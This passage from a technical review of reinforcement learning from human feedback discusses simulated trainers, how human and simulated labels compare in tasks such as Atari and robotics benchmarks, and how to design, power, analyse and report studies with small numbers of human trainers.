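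A simulated trainer can give feedback for hours at almost no cost. It applies the same rule to every algorithm and carries nothing over from one run to the next. Researchers can also change one aspect of its behavior while keeping the rest fixed. For example, they can lower the accuracy of its feedback from 80% to 60% and measure how much worse an algorithm performs. A person who makes more mistakes, by contrast, probably also responds more slowly or understands the task less well.

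A simulated trainer needs a known good policy or a task reward to generate its judgements, so simulation works only where somebody has already specified at least part of what success means.

### From a perfect trainer to a flawed one

In Mountain Car, a perfect simulated trainer is easy to write. After every step, it approves if the car accelerated in the direction it was already moving, and disapproves otherwise. People respond more slowly, get tired and make mistakes, so researchers add flaws to the simulated trainer.

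Griffith and colleagues gave their simulated trainer two settings, the probability *L* that it responds to an action and the probability *C* that its response is correct. *C* is the same quantity as in their formula from the first section, which turns the number of "right" labels minus "wrong" labels, Δ, into a probability that the action is the best one. If the agent takes the best action *n* times in some state, then on average

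$$\Delta = nL\,(2C-1)$$

If the agent takes this action 20 times, with *L* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.8, it can expect ten labels, eight "right" and two "wrong", so Δ is 6 and the formula gives a probability of 0.9998. If the trainer responds half as often, Δ falls to 3 and the probability is still 0.985. If the trainer still gives ten labels but is correct only 60% of the time, Δ is 2 and the probability drops to 0.69. Accuracy matters more than response rate here because lower accuracy both reduces the surplus of correct labels and makes each label count for less.

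This calculation requires the true value of *C*. An agent that used 0.8 when the true value was 0.6 would calculate the probability as 0.94 instead of 0.69. In a simulation, the researcher can give the agent the true value, but nobody knows it for a new human trainer. A simulated test that supplies it will therefore make the algorithm look better than it would be with human trainers.

In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021), Bignold and colleagues list seven traits, including accuracy and silence, and suggest how to program them.

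| Trait | In a person | In a program |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Some judgements are wrong | Reverse a share of the judgements |
| Availability | The trainer does not always respond | Stay silent on a share of the steps |
| Latency | Feedback arrives late | Delay some of the feedback |
| Reward bias | The trainer prefers praising or blaming | Make one kind of feedback more likely |
| Knowledge level | The trainer knows only part of the task | Give feedback in only some states |
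| Cognitive bias | The trainer has preconceptions about the task | Use a partly trained agent as the trainer |
| Concept drift | The trainer's goal changes over time | Change how much each goal counts during training |

A simulated trainer that lacks one human trait can hide a serious fault in an algorithm. In the grid world from earlier, the best route has 19 moves and reaching the goal ends the episode. Suppose a simulated trainer is never wrong but comments on 80% of the moves towards the goal and only 20% of the moves away from it. An agent that steps back and forth between two cells forever earns 0.8 and −0.2 in turn on average, which is worth about 30 at γ = 0.99. Walking to the goal is worth only 0.8 × 17.4, or about 14, so the agent never arrives. If the trainer instead comments on half of the moves in each direction, the loop is worth about 0.25 and the route 8.7, so the agent walks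 to the goal. An algorithm tested only with this balanced trainer would pass but fail with real people, who tend to praise more than they blame.

### Thirty-six trainers in Mountain Car

Simulation makes much larger experiments possible. Bignold and colleagues varied the accuracy and availability of simulated trainers from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. This gave 36 trainers, though the six with zero availability never give any input and are therefore identical. Each trained 100 agents for 100 episodes, for a total of 360,000 episodes. By comparison, the nineteen people in Knox and Stone's Mountain Car study supervised 1,140 episodes.

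The agents learned from task reward, with 1 added for each approval and 1 subtracted for each disapproval. Even a little accurate advice helped a great deal, and further advice helped less and less. Performance worsened quickly as accuracy fell, with the largest drop at 40%.

The size of that drop probably has more to do with the algorithm than with inaccurate advice in general. The average feedback for a good move is 2*C* − 1, which is +0.2 at an accuracy of 60% and −0.2 at 40%. These agents had no way to distinguish human reward from task reward, so below 50% the trainer was in effect rewarding bad driving. Griffith and colleagues' agent would still learn from such a trainer if it were given the trainer's accuracy, because a label carries as much information at 40% accuracy as at 60%.

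No people took part in this experiment. Its results can help predict how an agent would do with a trainer who is correct 80% of the time, but researchers still have to find out whether real trainers are that accurate and where they make mistakes. The simulated trainers made errors evenly across the valley, but in the same group's 2020 study, the people who told the car which way to accelerate made most of their mistakes in the middle, where the best action changes. So two trainers with the same accuracy could affect an agent quite differently.

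### A simulated trainer that compares clips

When feedback takes the form of preference labels, a perfect simulated trainer adds up the task reward in each of two clips and picks the clip with the higher total. Researchers had often tested new algorithms with this trainer alone. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, considered it unrealistic and published a benchmark with a more fallible one. For two clips of *H* steps, it prefers clip *i* to clip *j* with probability

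$$P(\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t,a^i_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^j_t,a^j_t)\right)}$$

Here *r* is the task reward. The constant β sets how reliably the trainer picks the better clip. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it approaches the perfect trainer. A discount γ below 1 gives less weight to rewards further from the end of the clip, so the trainer's choice depends more on the later steps.

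The program applies the same steps in the same order to each pair of clips. If both clips earn less than a set amount, it skips the pair. If their totals are nearly the same, it labels them equal. Otherwise it chooses a clip using the formula, then reverses that choice with probability ε. Lee and colleagues define six trainers, one perfect and five that each differ from it in one way.

| Trainer | Setting changed | Behaviour |
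|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Often picks the worse clip when the two are close |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Reverses one label in ten, however obvious the answer |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Refuses to compare two poor clips |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Calls similar clips equal |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

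Unlike the mistake-prone trainer, the stochastic trainer errs more often when two clips' totals are close. It picks the better clip 52% of the time when the totals differ by 0.1 and 99% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistake-prone trainer is right 90% of the time in both cases.

The myopic trainer can make predictable errors, favoring clips whose rewards come late. Suppose one ten-step clip earns a reward of 1 on each of its first six steps and another earns 1 on each of its last five. The first has the higher total, 6 against 5. With γ = 0.9, their weighted totals are about 3.1 and 4.1, so the myopic trainer prefers the second.

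The same β can make a simulated trainer more accurate in one task than in another. Multiplying all the rewards in a task by ten doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it makes the stochastic trainer far more accurate, since a difference of 0.5 becomes a difference of 5. Researchers who want equally fallible trainers across tasks need to match the share of wrong labels instead of β.

To compare algorithms, Lee and colleagues divide the agent's average return by that of an agent trained on the task reward itself:

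$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return when learning from preferences}}{\text{average return when learning from task reward}}$$

A normalised return of 0.8 means that the agent earned 80% as much as it would have with direct access to the score. The ratio makes sense only when returns are positive. In Mountain Car, an agent that needs 120 steps scores −120. If an agent with direct access to the score needed 120 steps, one that needed 240 would have a normalised return of 2 and look twice as good. For the two robot-arm tasks in the benchmark, Lee and colleagues used success rates instead.

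They tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, ten times with each trainer. PrefPPO updates Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method. PEBBLE adds a period of unsupervised exploration before the first labels and reuses old experience more efficiently. PEBBLE did better in most tasks. Both learned fairly well from the trainers that never gave a wrong label but often did poorly with the stochastic and mistake-prone ones.

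In a hard task with a four-legged robot, the trainers that skipped pairs or called them equal were more useful than the oracle. One possible reason is that the oracle has to choose even when two clips earn almost the same reward, and its label doesn't show that the difference was trivial. Performance with the oracle alone is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what an algorithm can do.

### How many simulated labels is a human label worth?

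These results describe how algorithms respond to different programs. To find out whether the programs resemble people, researchers have to train agents with both.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* made this comparison in eight simulated robotics tasks. Agents learned from either 700 comparisons labelled by humans or 350, 700 or 1,400 labelled by a perfect simulated trainer. If 700 human labels produce about the same learning curve as 350 simulated ones, human labels are half as efficient. By this measure, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, and in one task they did better. In seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels usually did as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and were often comparable to 3,300 simulated ones.

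These exchange rates are rough. Each human curve comes from a single run, while the simulated curves average five runs in the robotics tasks and three in Atari. A second group of labellers could have moved any human curve up or down by an unknown amount. In two of the eight robotics tasks, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. The other labellers were contractors who did not know the algorithm. In another task, progress was irregular because a contractor did not keep to the usual labelling schedule, which a simulated labeller would have followed.

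Christiano and colleagues also removed a penalty for large forces at the joints from the original robotics rewards, because people cannot see these forces in a clip. The human and simulated trainers therefore agreed more closely about the goal than they would have in the original tasks.

### When people teach a different goal

Human labels did better than simulated ones in Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and this hint helped more than the bonus for staying upright in the task reward. The instructions may therefore explain the result, rather than human insight, and a simulated trainer with a better bonus might have matched it.

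In the racing game Enduro, an agent earns points by passing other cars, which it rarely does by chance, so a simulated trainer based only on points has little to reward at first. Human labellers tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, even though the score does not record that progress. The agent they trained did better than one trained on the game's own score with a standard algorithm.

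The same habit can also do harm. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had agents in nine games first imitate an expert player and then learn from preferences. Human feedback was better than simulated feedback only in Beamrider. It was similar in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult exploration game.

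In Pong and Breakout, the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The resulting reward model sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the labellers penalised deaths, although deaths don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but this trapped it in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging it to explore further.

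People also make mistakes, and Ibarz and colleagues used a simulated trainer to estimate how much these matter. They found that their labellers made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time. When they reversed a similar share of the simulated labels, performance hardly changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes can therefore explain part of the poor result in that game, but probably not the failures in Pong and Breakout.

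Random mistakes can do less harm than a different goal. Suppose a trainer labels 1,000 pairs of clips, 100 of which compare scoring a point with hitting the ball. A simulated trainer that reverses 10% of its labels at random will get about 90 of these 100 right, so the reward model learns that scoring is better. A person who cares more about hitting the ball gets all 100 wrong and might get the other 900 right. Both trainers would then be 90% accurate, but the person teaches the agent to value hitting the ball over scoring. More labels would help with the random mistakes but not with the different goal.

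The size of the gap in these experiments is still uncertain. The simulated trainer labelled new clips after every round of training, while people labelled them about every six hours, or roughly once every twelve rounds. Some of the human disadvantage may come from this delay. The analysis of the reward models also used the only available run with human feedback, but the best of several runs with simulated feedback.

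The gap between human and simulated trainers can also change with the algorithm. In 2017, the agent trained by people never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In 2018, the agents also had expert demonstrations and used a different learning algorithm, and Q\*bert was not among the games in which human trainers did clearly worse. Over short stretches, the human-trained reward model did not reflect differences such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but over long stretches its rewards followed the score well.

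### Does the better algorithm stay better?

A simulator might misjudge how well people will do and still identify the best algorithm. For someone choosing between algorithms, that would be enough.

An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, compared three methods using both human and simulated labels. All three learn from fixed recordings, without new practice. Their own method, DPPO, moves the policy closer to the preferred clips and away from the others, without a reward model. The other two fit a reward model using Preference Transformer, then learn a policy from it with either IQL or CQL.

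With human labels on six simulated movement tasks, DPPO had an average score of 78.8, compared with 67.8 for the IQL version and 62.2 for the CQL version. An and colleagues then replaced the people with a perfect simulated trainer. On average, DPPO and the IQL version did about as well as before, but the CQL version did much worse. An evaluation that used only the simulated trainer would have correctly ranked DPPO first, but it would have greatly underestimated how well the CQL version does with human labels.

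An and colleagues conclude that human and simulated preferences are not interchangeable, but they do not establish why only one method was affected. The two versions with a reward model fit it in the same way, so the explanation must involve how CQL uses the model. CQL also did better with human preferences than with simulated ones, even though people make mistakes and the simulated trainer does not.

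Kharyal and colleagues obtained a more encouraging result with R4, their method for learning from ratings, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", instead of comparisons. R4 takes one recorded behaviour from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and adjusts the reward model until this ranking matches the ratings. In simulation, a program assigned the ratings by dividing the range of task returns into intervals, and the researchers selected the same number of behaviours from each class.

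Kharyal and colleagues then recruited eight people, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two simulated robot tasks. Seven people rated a robot arm that reaches for a target, and six rated a hopping robot. For each person and task, the researchers trained five reward models from the ratings and used each model to train a separate agent.

The human ratings were quite different from the simulated ones. People could choose how many classes to use, and they used between 4 and 12. Some put only one behaviour in a class, so R4 has to use that behaviour every time it needs an example from the class. People also often gave different ratings to behaviours with similar task returns, which the simulated trainer does only near the border between two intervals.

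Yet the agents R4 trained from human ratings did only slightly worse than those it trained from simulated ratings. R4 also did significantly better with people than an earlier rating-based method (p < 0.006 in both tasks), as it had in simulation. One explanation is that disagreement about two similar behaviours does little harm as long as people still rate very good behaviour above very bad behaviour.

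However, the study tested a fairly easy case. People rated a fixed set of recordings, so no agent changed in response to their ratings and the raters had no reason to change their standards. The robots' tasks were also simple enough that people's idea of good behaviour probably matched the task reward, unlike that of the labellers in Pong.

### What the program leaves out

A simulated trainer can be reset after every run, which is an advantage but also its main weakness, because real trainers change as they train. They learn what the agent can do and lose patience. MacGlashan and colleagues also found, using a virtual dog, that people judge the same action differently depending on how well the agent has behaved so far.

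A programmer can build some of this into a simulated trainer, for example by making its availability fall over the session to imitate fatigue. In their simulations with a live agent, Kharyal and colleagues let the rating classes change over time. Early on, the classes made fine distinctions between poor attempts, and these later merged into a single low class. They based this on evidence that people adjust their internal standards over time. But their human participants rated only fixed recordings, so the study could not check whether people would change their ratings in this way.

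GUIDE's network learned to imitate its trainer's feedback from data instead of relying on a programmer's guess. But it reflects the trainer's standards at the time the feedback stopped, while the agent continues to change.

A simulated trainer can also follow a simple rule where a person would use knowledge of the task. In *MENTOR*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe a method in which trainers compare intermediate goals for an agent, though a script provided most of the labels in their experiments. They suggest that the better goal can be chosen by its distance from the final destination. One of their tasks takes place in four connected rooms, where a point can be close in a straight line but hard to reach because a wall is in the way. A person looking at the map would see the wall, but a script that measured straight-line distance would not account for it.

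Simulated trainers leave out goals that nobody has written as a reward function, and this omission is the hardest to repair. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. They had no reward function for a good backflip, so they could not build a perfect simulated trainer for it. Success with simulated trainers is therefore only indirect evidence about tasks like the backflip.

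### How to validate a simulator

A simulated trainer is a model of human behaviour, and researchers can test it like any other model. Bignold and colleagues adopt three principles from research on spoken dialogue systems, where developers have long used simulated users. The simulator should do nothing that the intended users would not do (consistency), be able to do everything they might do (completeness), and produce unusual as well as typical behaviour (variation). A simulator that imitated the average participant in the rating study would not satisfy the variation principle, because it would never use as few as 4 classes or as many as 12.

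To apply these principles, researchers need recordings of real trainers. They can estimate the simulator's settings from some of the trainers and then check its predictions on the others. If people approve of an action in 40% of cases, the simulator should approve of it about as often. Researchers should compare the labels separately for each kind of situation, because comparing overall accuracy is not enough, as the example with 1,000 pairs showed. They should also check whether the errors are scattered or always in the same direction.

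Two trainers who give similar labels might still produce different agents, so the next step is to train agents with both. Researchers did this kind of test by adding random presses to logs from the 2015 Tetris experiment, and Ibarz and colleagues did another by reversing some of the simulated labels. Both studies used simulation to test a specific explanation of what people had done, which is a more modest use than replacing them.

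If the simulator is meant to help choose between algorithms, researchers should check that it ranks several of them in the same order as people do, with similar gaps between them. A check on two algorithms provides little evidence about a third. If An and colleagues had tried only DPPO and the IQL version, they would have found no sign of a problem.

The recordings also need to cover the whole range of behaviour the simulator will judge. If they all show a clumsy agent, the simulator may have learned only how people respond to clumsy agents, and its feedback to a skilled one will be unreliable. A new algorithm can create this problem by producing behaviour that no earlier trainer saw, so researchers would have to collect some new human feedback on that algorithm's agents before relying on the simulator to evaluate it.

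## How many trainers does a conclusion need?

Suppose ten people each train one agent, and researchers test every agent on 100 episodes. That gives 1,000 test results, but if one of the ten people is an exceptionally good teacher, 100 of those results are high for the same reason. For a conclusion about trainers in general, the unit of analysis is therefore the trainer, and the researchers have only ten independent observations, however many episodes the agents play.

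### Trainers, sessions and episodes

Some people teach better than others. The same person also gets different results from one session to the next, because attention varies and the learning algorithm makes random choices. Even a frozen policy does better in some test episodes than in others. Let *T*, *S* and *E* be the variances between trainers, sessions and episodes. If *n* trainers each hold *m* sessions, and researchers test each resulting agent on *k* episodes, the variance of the average score is

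$$\frac{T}{n} + \frac{S}{nm} + \frac{E}{nmk}$$

Each term is a variance divided by the number of independent draws from that source of variation. There are *nmk* episodes but only *n* trainers, so adding sessions or episodes per trainer doesn't change the first term.

Take *T* = 400, *S* = 100 and *E* = 1600, in squared percentage points. Trainers then differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, and one trainer's sessions with a standard deviation of 10. These values would fit a task in which agents succeed 70% of the time on average. With one session per trainer, the standard error is the square root of the three terms added together:

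| Trainers | Episodes per agent | *T*/*n* | *S*/*n* | *E*/(*nk*) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 0.16 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

Running ten times as many test episodes barely reduces the standard error, while recruiting four times as many trainers halves it. Holding four sessions with each of the ten trainers would take as many sessions as recruiting 40 people for one session each, but the standard error would still be 6.5.

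Researchers who treated the 1,000 episodes as independent would calculate a standard error of about 1.4 points instead of 7.2. If they compared two equally good methods this way, with ten trainers each, they would find a "significant" difference about 70% of the time. The same mistake occurs in tests of language models when researchers sample several answers to each question. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such tests, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error. For studies with human trainers, the simplest remedy is to average each trainer's results into one score and analyse those scores.

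### Detecting a ten-point difference

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant result if there is a real difference of a given size. For two separate groups of trainers and a true difference of δ, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(T + \frac{S}{m} + \frac{E}{mk}\right)$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. In the example, the bracket on the right is 400 + 100 + 16 = 516, so detecting a 10-point difference takes about 81 trainers per group (162 in total). Detecting a 5-point difference would take four times as many. With ten trainers per group, researchers can reliably detect only differences of nearly 30 points or more. Most studies of live feedback have had fewer than ten trainers in total.

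The formula requires estimates of the variances. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) derives a similar formula for language models and estimates the variances from earlier data with many answers per question. It recommends sampling whole clusters of related questions when using only part of such data. For human trainers, this means keeping all of each person's sessions and episodes together.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If ten pilot trainers produced the figure of 516, and scores followed a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true value would run from about 244 to 1,720. The number of trainers needed per group could therefore be from 38 to 270.

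### Using each trainer twice

A within-subject design removes *T* if a trainer's skill adds the same amount to both of that person's scores. The variance of the difference between the two scores is then

$$2\left(S + \frac{E}{k}\right) = 2 \times 116 = 232$$

and detecting 10 points takes about 18 trainers, or 20 with a correction for small samples. Twenty people replace 162.

This assumes that someone who is good with one method is equally good with the other. But a person with quick reactions might do well with key presses and have no advantage in comparing clips. If ρ is the correlation between trainers' underlying skill with the two methods, the variance of the difference becomes

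$$2T(1-\rho) + 2\left(S + \frac{E}{k}\right)$$

The study needs about 50 trainers at ρ = 0.5 and 81 at ρ = 0. Even 81 is half as many as the between-subject design needs, because each person trains two agents.

Carry-over between sessions can eliminate the saving. Suppose that experience with method A adds 20 points more to a later session with B than experience with B adds to a later session with A. Averaged over both orders, B will look 10 points better than it is. Researchers can test for carry-over by adding each trainer's two scores and comparing the totals between those who started with A and those who started with B. But each total includes the trainer's skill twice. With 20 trainers and equally good skill transfer, the standard error of this comparison is 19 points, so the test would usually miss a carry-over of 20. If the researchers use only the first sessions, they have ten trainers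 per group and can again detect only differences of nearly 30 points or more. Within-subject designs are therefore safest when trainers have practised enough beforehand that the first session teaches them little.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends a similar pairing for experiments without human trainers, in which experimenters run both algorithms under the same random conditions and analyse the difference within each pair. This works best when the agent and the environment have separate random number generators. Otherwise, a larger neural network uses more random numbers to set its starting weights, and the two agents begin in different places even though they share a seed. With human trainers, experimenters can give both of a trainer's agents the same series of starting positions, but they cannot reset the trainer between agents.

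### Retraining on recorded feedback

Researchers who cannot recruit more people can train several agents on the feedback that each person has already given. This averages out the algorithm's random choices but leaves the differences between people. Suppose that half of the session variance *S* comes from the algorithm and half from changes in the person's teaching. If researchers train *R* agents on each recorded session, the variance is

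$$\frac{T + 50}{n} + \frac{50}{nR} + \frac{E}{nRk}$$

Training 20 agents on each of ten trainers' recordings gives 200 agents to test but lowers the standard error only from 7.2 to 6.7 points. More retraining would hardly lower it further. Repeated training on the same labels could have reduced the uncertainty of the single human runs from 2017 in the same limited way.

A recording also contains no judgement of routes that the retrained agent finds but the original never took. Even on a familiar route, the trainer might judge the new agent differently. Ji and Chen argue that trainers praise exploration early in training and later expect the agent to head for the goal. As evidence, they mapped each trainer's recorded clips, placing similar ones close together, and found that neighbouring clips often had very different ratings. The maps don't show when the trainers gave each rating, so inattention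 or slow reactions could also explain the pattern. But if standards do rise as an agent improves, a faster learner would have met the higher standards sooner than the recording suggests.

Ji and Chen wanted to know how to continue training after the person has left, and reusing feedback suits that question better than most. Each method started from the same saved agents and the same recorded feedback from GUIDE's 50 trainers, so differences between trainers affected all the methods alike.

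Their voting method needs more careful analysis because all 50 reward models vote on the labels from which every agent learns. The agents start with different policies, but they are not 50 independent tests of learning from a group's judgement. Another group of trainers might have produced different votes and shifted all 50 agents together, and the spread between these agents would not show how large that shift could be. Researchers could estimate it by dividing the trainers into five panels of ten, letting each panel vote separately and treating the panel as the unit of analysis. This would give five observations, but of groups of ten trainers rather than 50.

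### Ten experts and two interfaces

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the study of pairwise and groupwise comparison described earlier, shows what ten trainers can and cannot establish. The trainers were experts who had used reinforcement learning for an average of two and a half years. The groupwise interface let them browse a map of the robot's behaviours and choose groups of clips to compare. Agents trained with it earned an average task reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained with the pairwise interface. Seven of the ten experts trained a better agent with the groupwise interface.

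A sign test ignores the size of each difference and asks how surprising seven out of ten would be if each interface were equally likely to win. The probability of seven or more wins is

$$\frac{120 + 45 + 10 + 1}{2^{10}} = \frac{176}{1024} \approx 0.17$$

The two-sided p-value, which also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, is 0.34. This agrees with the researchers' statement that they cannot claim statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such experts who would do better with the new interface runs from 35% to 93%.

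The lack of significance is weak evidence that the interfaces are equally good. With ten people, a two-sided sign test needs at least nine wins to reach the 5% level. If the new interface is better for 70% of experts, a study of this size has only a 15% chance of getting that result, and reaching 80% power would take about 50 people.

A test that uses the size of the differences might detect an effect with fewer people, but exceptional sessions would also affect it more. For example, the best agent earned a reward of over 2,500. Replacing that reward with the average of the other nine agents from the new interface would shrink the gap between the interfaces by about 40%.

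Ten trainers were enough to conclude that people produce more preference labels with the new interface. Nine of the ten did so, which gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the average increase was 86.7% in the same amount of time. Part of this increase arises because, after someone compares two groups, the software draws pairs of clips from them and labels each pair accordingly, so the count includes pairs that the person never compared directly. Even so, the share of labels that contradicted the task reward was slightly lower with the new interface, at 10.8% compared with 12.8%.

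The headline result in the abstract, a 69.34% increase in final return, came from simulated trainers rather than the experts, on six tasks with five runs per task for each method. The simulated user of the new interface chose comparisons by looking at the groups' true rewards, which a person can only guess from the clips. The percentage is also probably a difference on a rescaled score rather than an ordinary increase. The study reports gains over pairwise comparison of 69.34% for the interactive method and 41.3% for groupwise comparison without browsing, and a gap of 28.04% between the two. That gap is the first figure minus the second, whereas ordinary percentage increases would put the interactive method about 20% ahead.

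The difference between the simulated interactive and pairwise methods was significant (p = 0.0095), but the simulation contains no variation between people. The p-value is therefore evidence that the difference would hold with new random seeds, and much weaker evidence that it would hold with new trainers.

Some useful conclusions need few trainers. One successful lay trainer is enough to show that lay training is possible. If all ten trainers in a random sample succeed, researchers can be 95% confident that at least 74% of the population sampled would succeed, and 29 successes out of 29 raise the 74% to 90%. Comparing two similar methods takes more trainers. Patterson and colleagues liken researchers who cannot do enough runs to an animal laboratory that can afford only one rat. A group that needs 162 trainers but can recruit only ten has to do different research, as that laboratory would.

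### Models and resampling

When trainers hold several sessions, or different numbers of them, a mixed-effects model can use all the data without treating the episodes as independent. For trainer *i*, session *j* and test episode *l*, it might be

$$y_{ijl} = \mu + \beta\,\text{method}_{ij} + \gamma\,\text{position}_{ij} + u_i + v_{ij} + e_{ijl}$$

Here β is the effect of the method and γ the effect of going second. The random terms *u*, *v* and *e* have variances *T*, *S* and *E*, which the software estimates from the data. If trainers might differ in how much they benefit from a method, β should also vary between trainers. Otherwise, the estimate of the average benefit can look more certain than it is. For episodes that end in success or failure, researchers can use a logistic version of the model.

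If each trainer completes only one session, no model can separate *T* from *S*, because a high score could come from a skilled trainer or from an unusually good session. A between-subject comparison needs only their sum, but to plan a within-subject study, researchers need to know how much of the variation will cancel. Estimating that requires some people to train more than once with the same method.

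The bootstrap requires fewer assumptions about how the scores are distributed. A program draws *n* trainers at random from the *n* in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of those averages forms the confidence interval. Each draw must include all of that trainer's sessions and episodes, because drawing episodes separately would again make the interval far too narrow.

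Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested bootstrap intervals on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. The intervals were too narrow with three runs per game but wide enough with about ten. But ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, while a study with ten trainers and one task has only ten. Even for normally distributed scores, a simple bootstrap interval from ten trainers is almost a fifth narrower than the standard interval based on the *t* distribution.

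Agarwal and colleagues draw runs separately for each game. That would be wrong for GUIDE's data, because the same 50 people trained agents in all three games. Each draw should instead take a person and all three agents that person trained.

Rare failures can make any interval from a small sample unreliable. Patterson and colleagues give the example of DQN, a widely used deep learning algorithm, on a task where about 5% of its runs fail badly. Ten runs include no such failure about 60% of the time, and the researcher then overestimates the average and thinks the results hardly vary. In this example, about 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap intervals and 30 gave a good estimate of the average. The same probabilities apply to human trainers if one in twenty produces a hopeless agent.

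### When the average describes nobody

Patterson and colleagues also trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car. The average final return was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a smaller group around −250. The scores in the 2012 Tetris experiment also fell into two groups, and a plot of every trainer's result would show them.

A median is less sensitive to extreme scores than a mean, but it can be unstable when the two humps are of similar size. Suppose 11 people each train a Tetris agent, and six of the agents clear about 100 lines while five clear about one. The median is about 100. If one of the six successful trainers had failed instead, the median would drop to about one, while the share of trainers who succeed would fall only from 55% to 45%.

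Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less affected by outliers than the mean, and in their tests it needed far fewer runs than the median to detect an improvement. With human trainers, though, it can hide important failures. If 15 of 20 trainers reach 80% success and five never succeed, the interquartile mean is 80%, the same as if nobody had failed. Patterson and colleagues object that it hides DQN's failures in the same way. They consider the measure most useful across a collection of tasks, where a few very easy or nearly impossible ones would otherwise dominate the average.

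A performance profile keeps all the scores. The milestone plots for GUIDE are performance profiles of trainers instead of the usual training runs. Agarwal and colleagues add a bootstrap band around the curve, which matters when there are few trainers. If half of the trainers reach a milestone, the standard error of that share is 7 percentage points with 50 trainers and 16 with ten.

Confidence intervals also shrink as a study grows, so a narrow one does not mean that most trainers get similar results. Patterson and colleagues suggest describing that variation with tolerance intervals, which aim to contain a chosen share of future agents with a chosen level of confidence. Without assumptions about the distribution of scores, a study needs 46 trainers for 95% confidence that the range from the worst agent to the best contains at least 90% of the population. With ten trainers, the same confidence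 holds only for about 61% of the population.

All of these summaries depend on keeping the bad runs. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known five-run result for SAC, another deep learning algorithm. After they added an exploration phase that the original paper did not mention, their average over 30 runs came close to the published one, but their runs varied more. They got closer still by selecting the best five of the 30. This does not prove that anyone selected the original runs, but it shows how selection can make an algorithm look better and more reliable. Excluding trainers based on their results carries the same risk.

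### Counting the tests

A study with several methods and measures has many chances to find a significant difference by luck. If there are no real differences and a researcher runs nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 37%.

The simplest protection against false positives from multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method protects equally well and misses fewer real effects. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first product above 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The *evalci* library applies either method to every pairwise comparison.

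The groupwise-comparison study shows why researchers should decide in advance which tests to correct together. Its simulations produced nine p-values: three for final reward, three for the number of labels, and three for final reward when every method gets the same number of labels. The main result has a p-value of 0.0095. If only the three tests of final reward are corrected together, Holm's method multiplies this by three, and the result remains significant at 0.028. If all nine tests are corrected together, 0.0095 is the second-smallest p-value, so Holm's method multiplies it by eight, giving 0.076, which is not significant. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, the result would remain significant even among all nine.

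Patterson and colleagues suggest asking a narrower question with fewer comparisons. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they also prefer reporting an interval for the size of a difference to reporting whether it is significant. From an interval of −4 to 24 points, for example, a reader can see that the study was too small to settle the question.

### What a paper must report

Agarwal and colleagues urge researchers to publish the result of every run. To redo the analysis of a study with human trainers, a reader needs:

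- a table with one row per session, giving an anonymous trainer number, the method, its position in the order, the final score and the number of test episodes;
- the number of people who started, finished and were left out, with the reason for each exclusion and the scores of those excluded;
- how the researchers assigned people to methods and orders;
- the main measure, the time of testing and any threshold, with a note of which choices the researchers made before seeing the data;
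- every comparison they ran, and any correction they applied;
- what each error bar means, and whether it comes from trainers, sessions, random seeds or episodes;
- which agents learned from the same recorded or pooled feedback;
- the time-stamped feedback, the code and the settings for each method, including how the researchers chose them.
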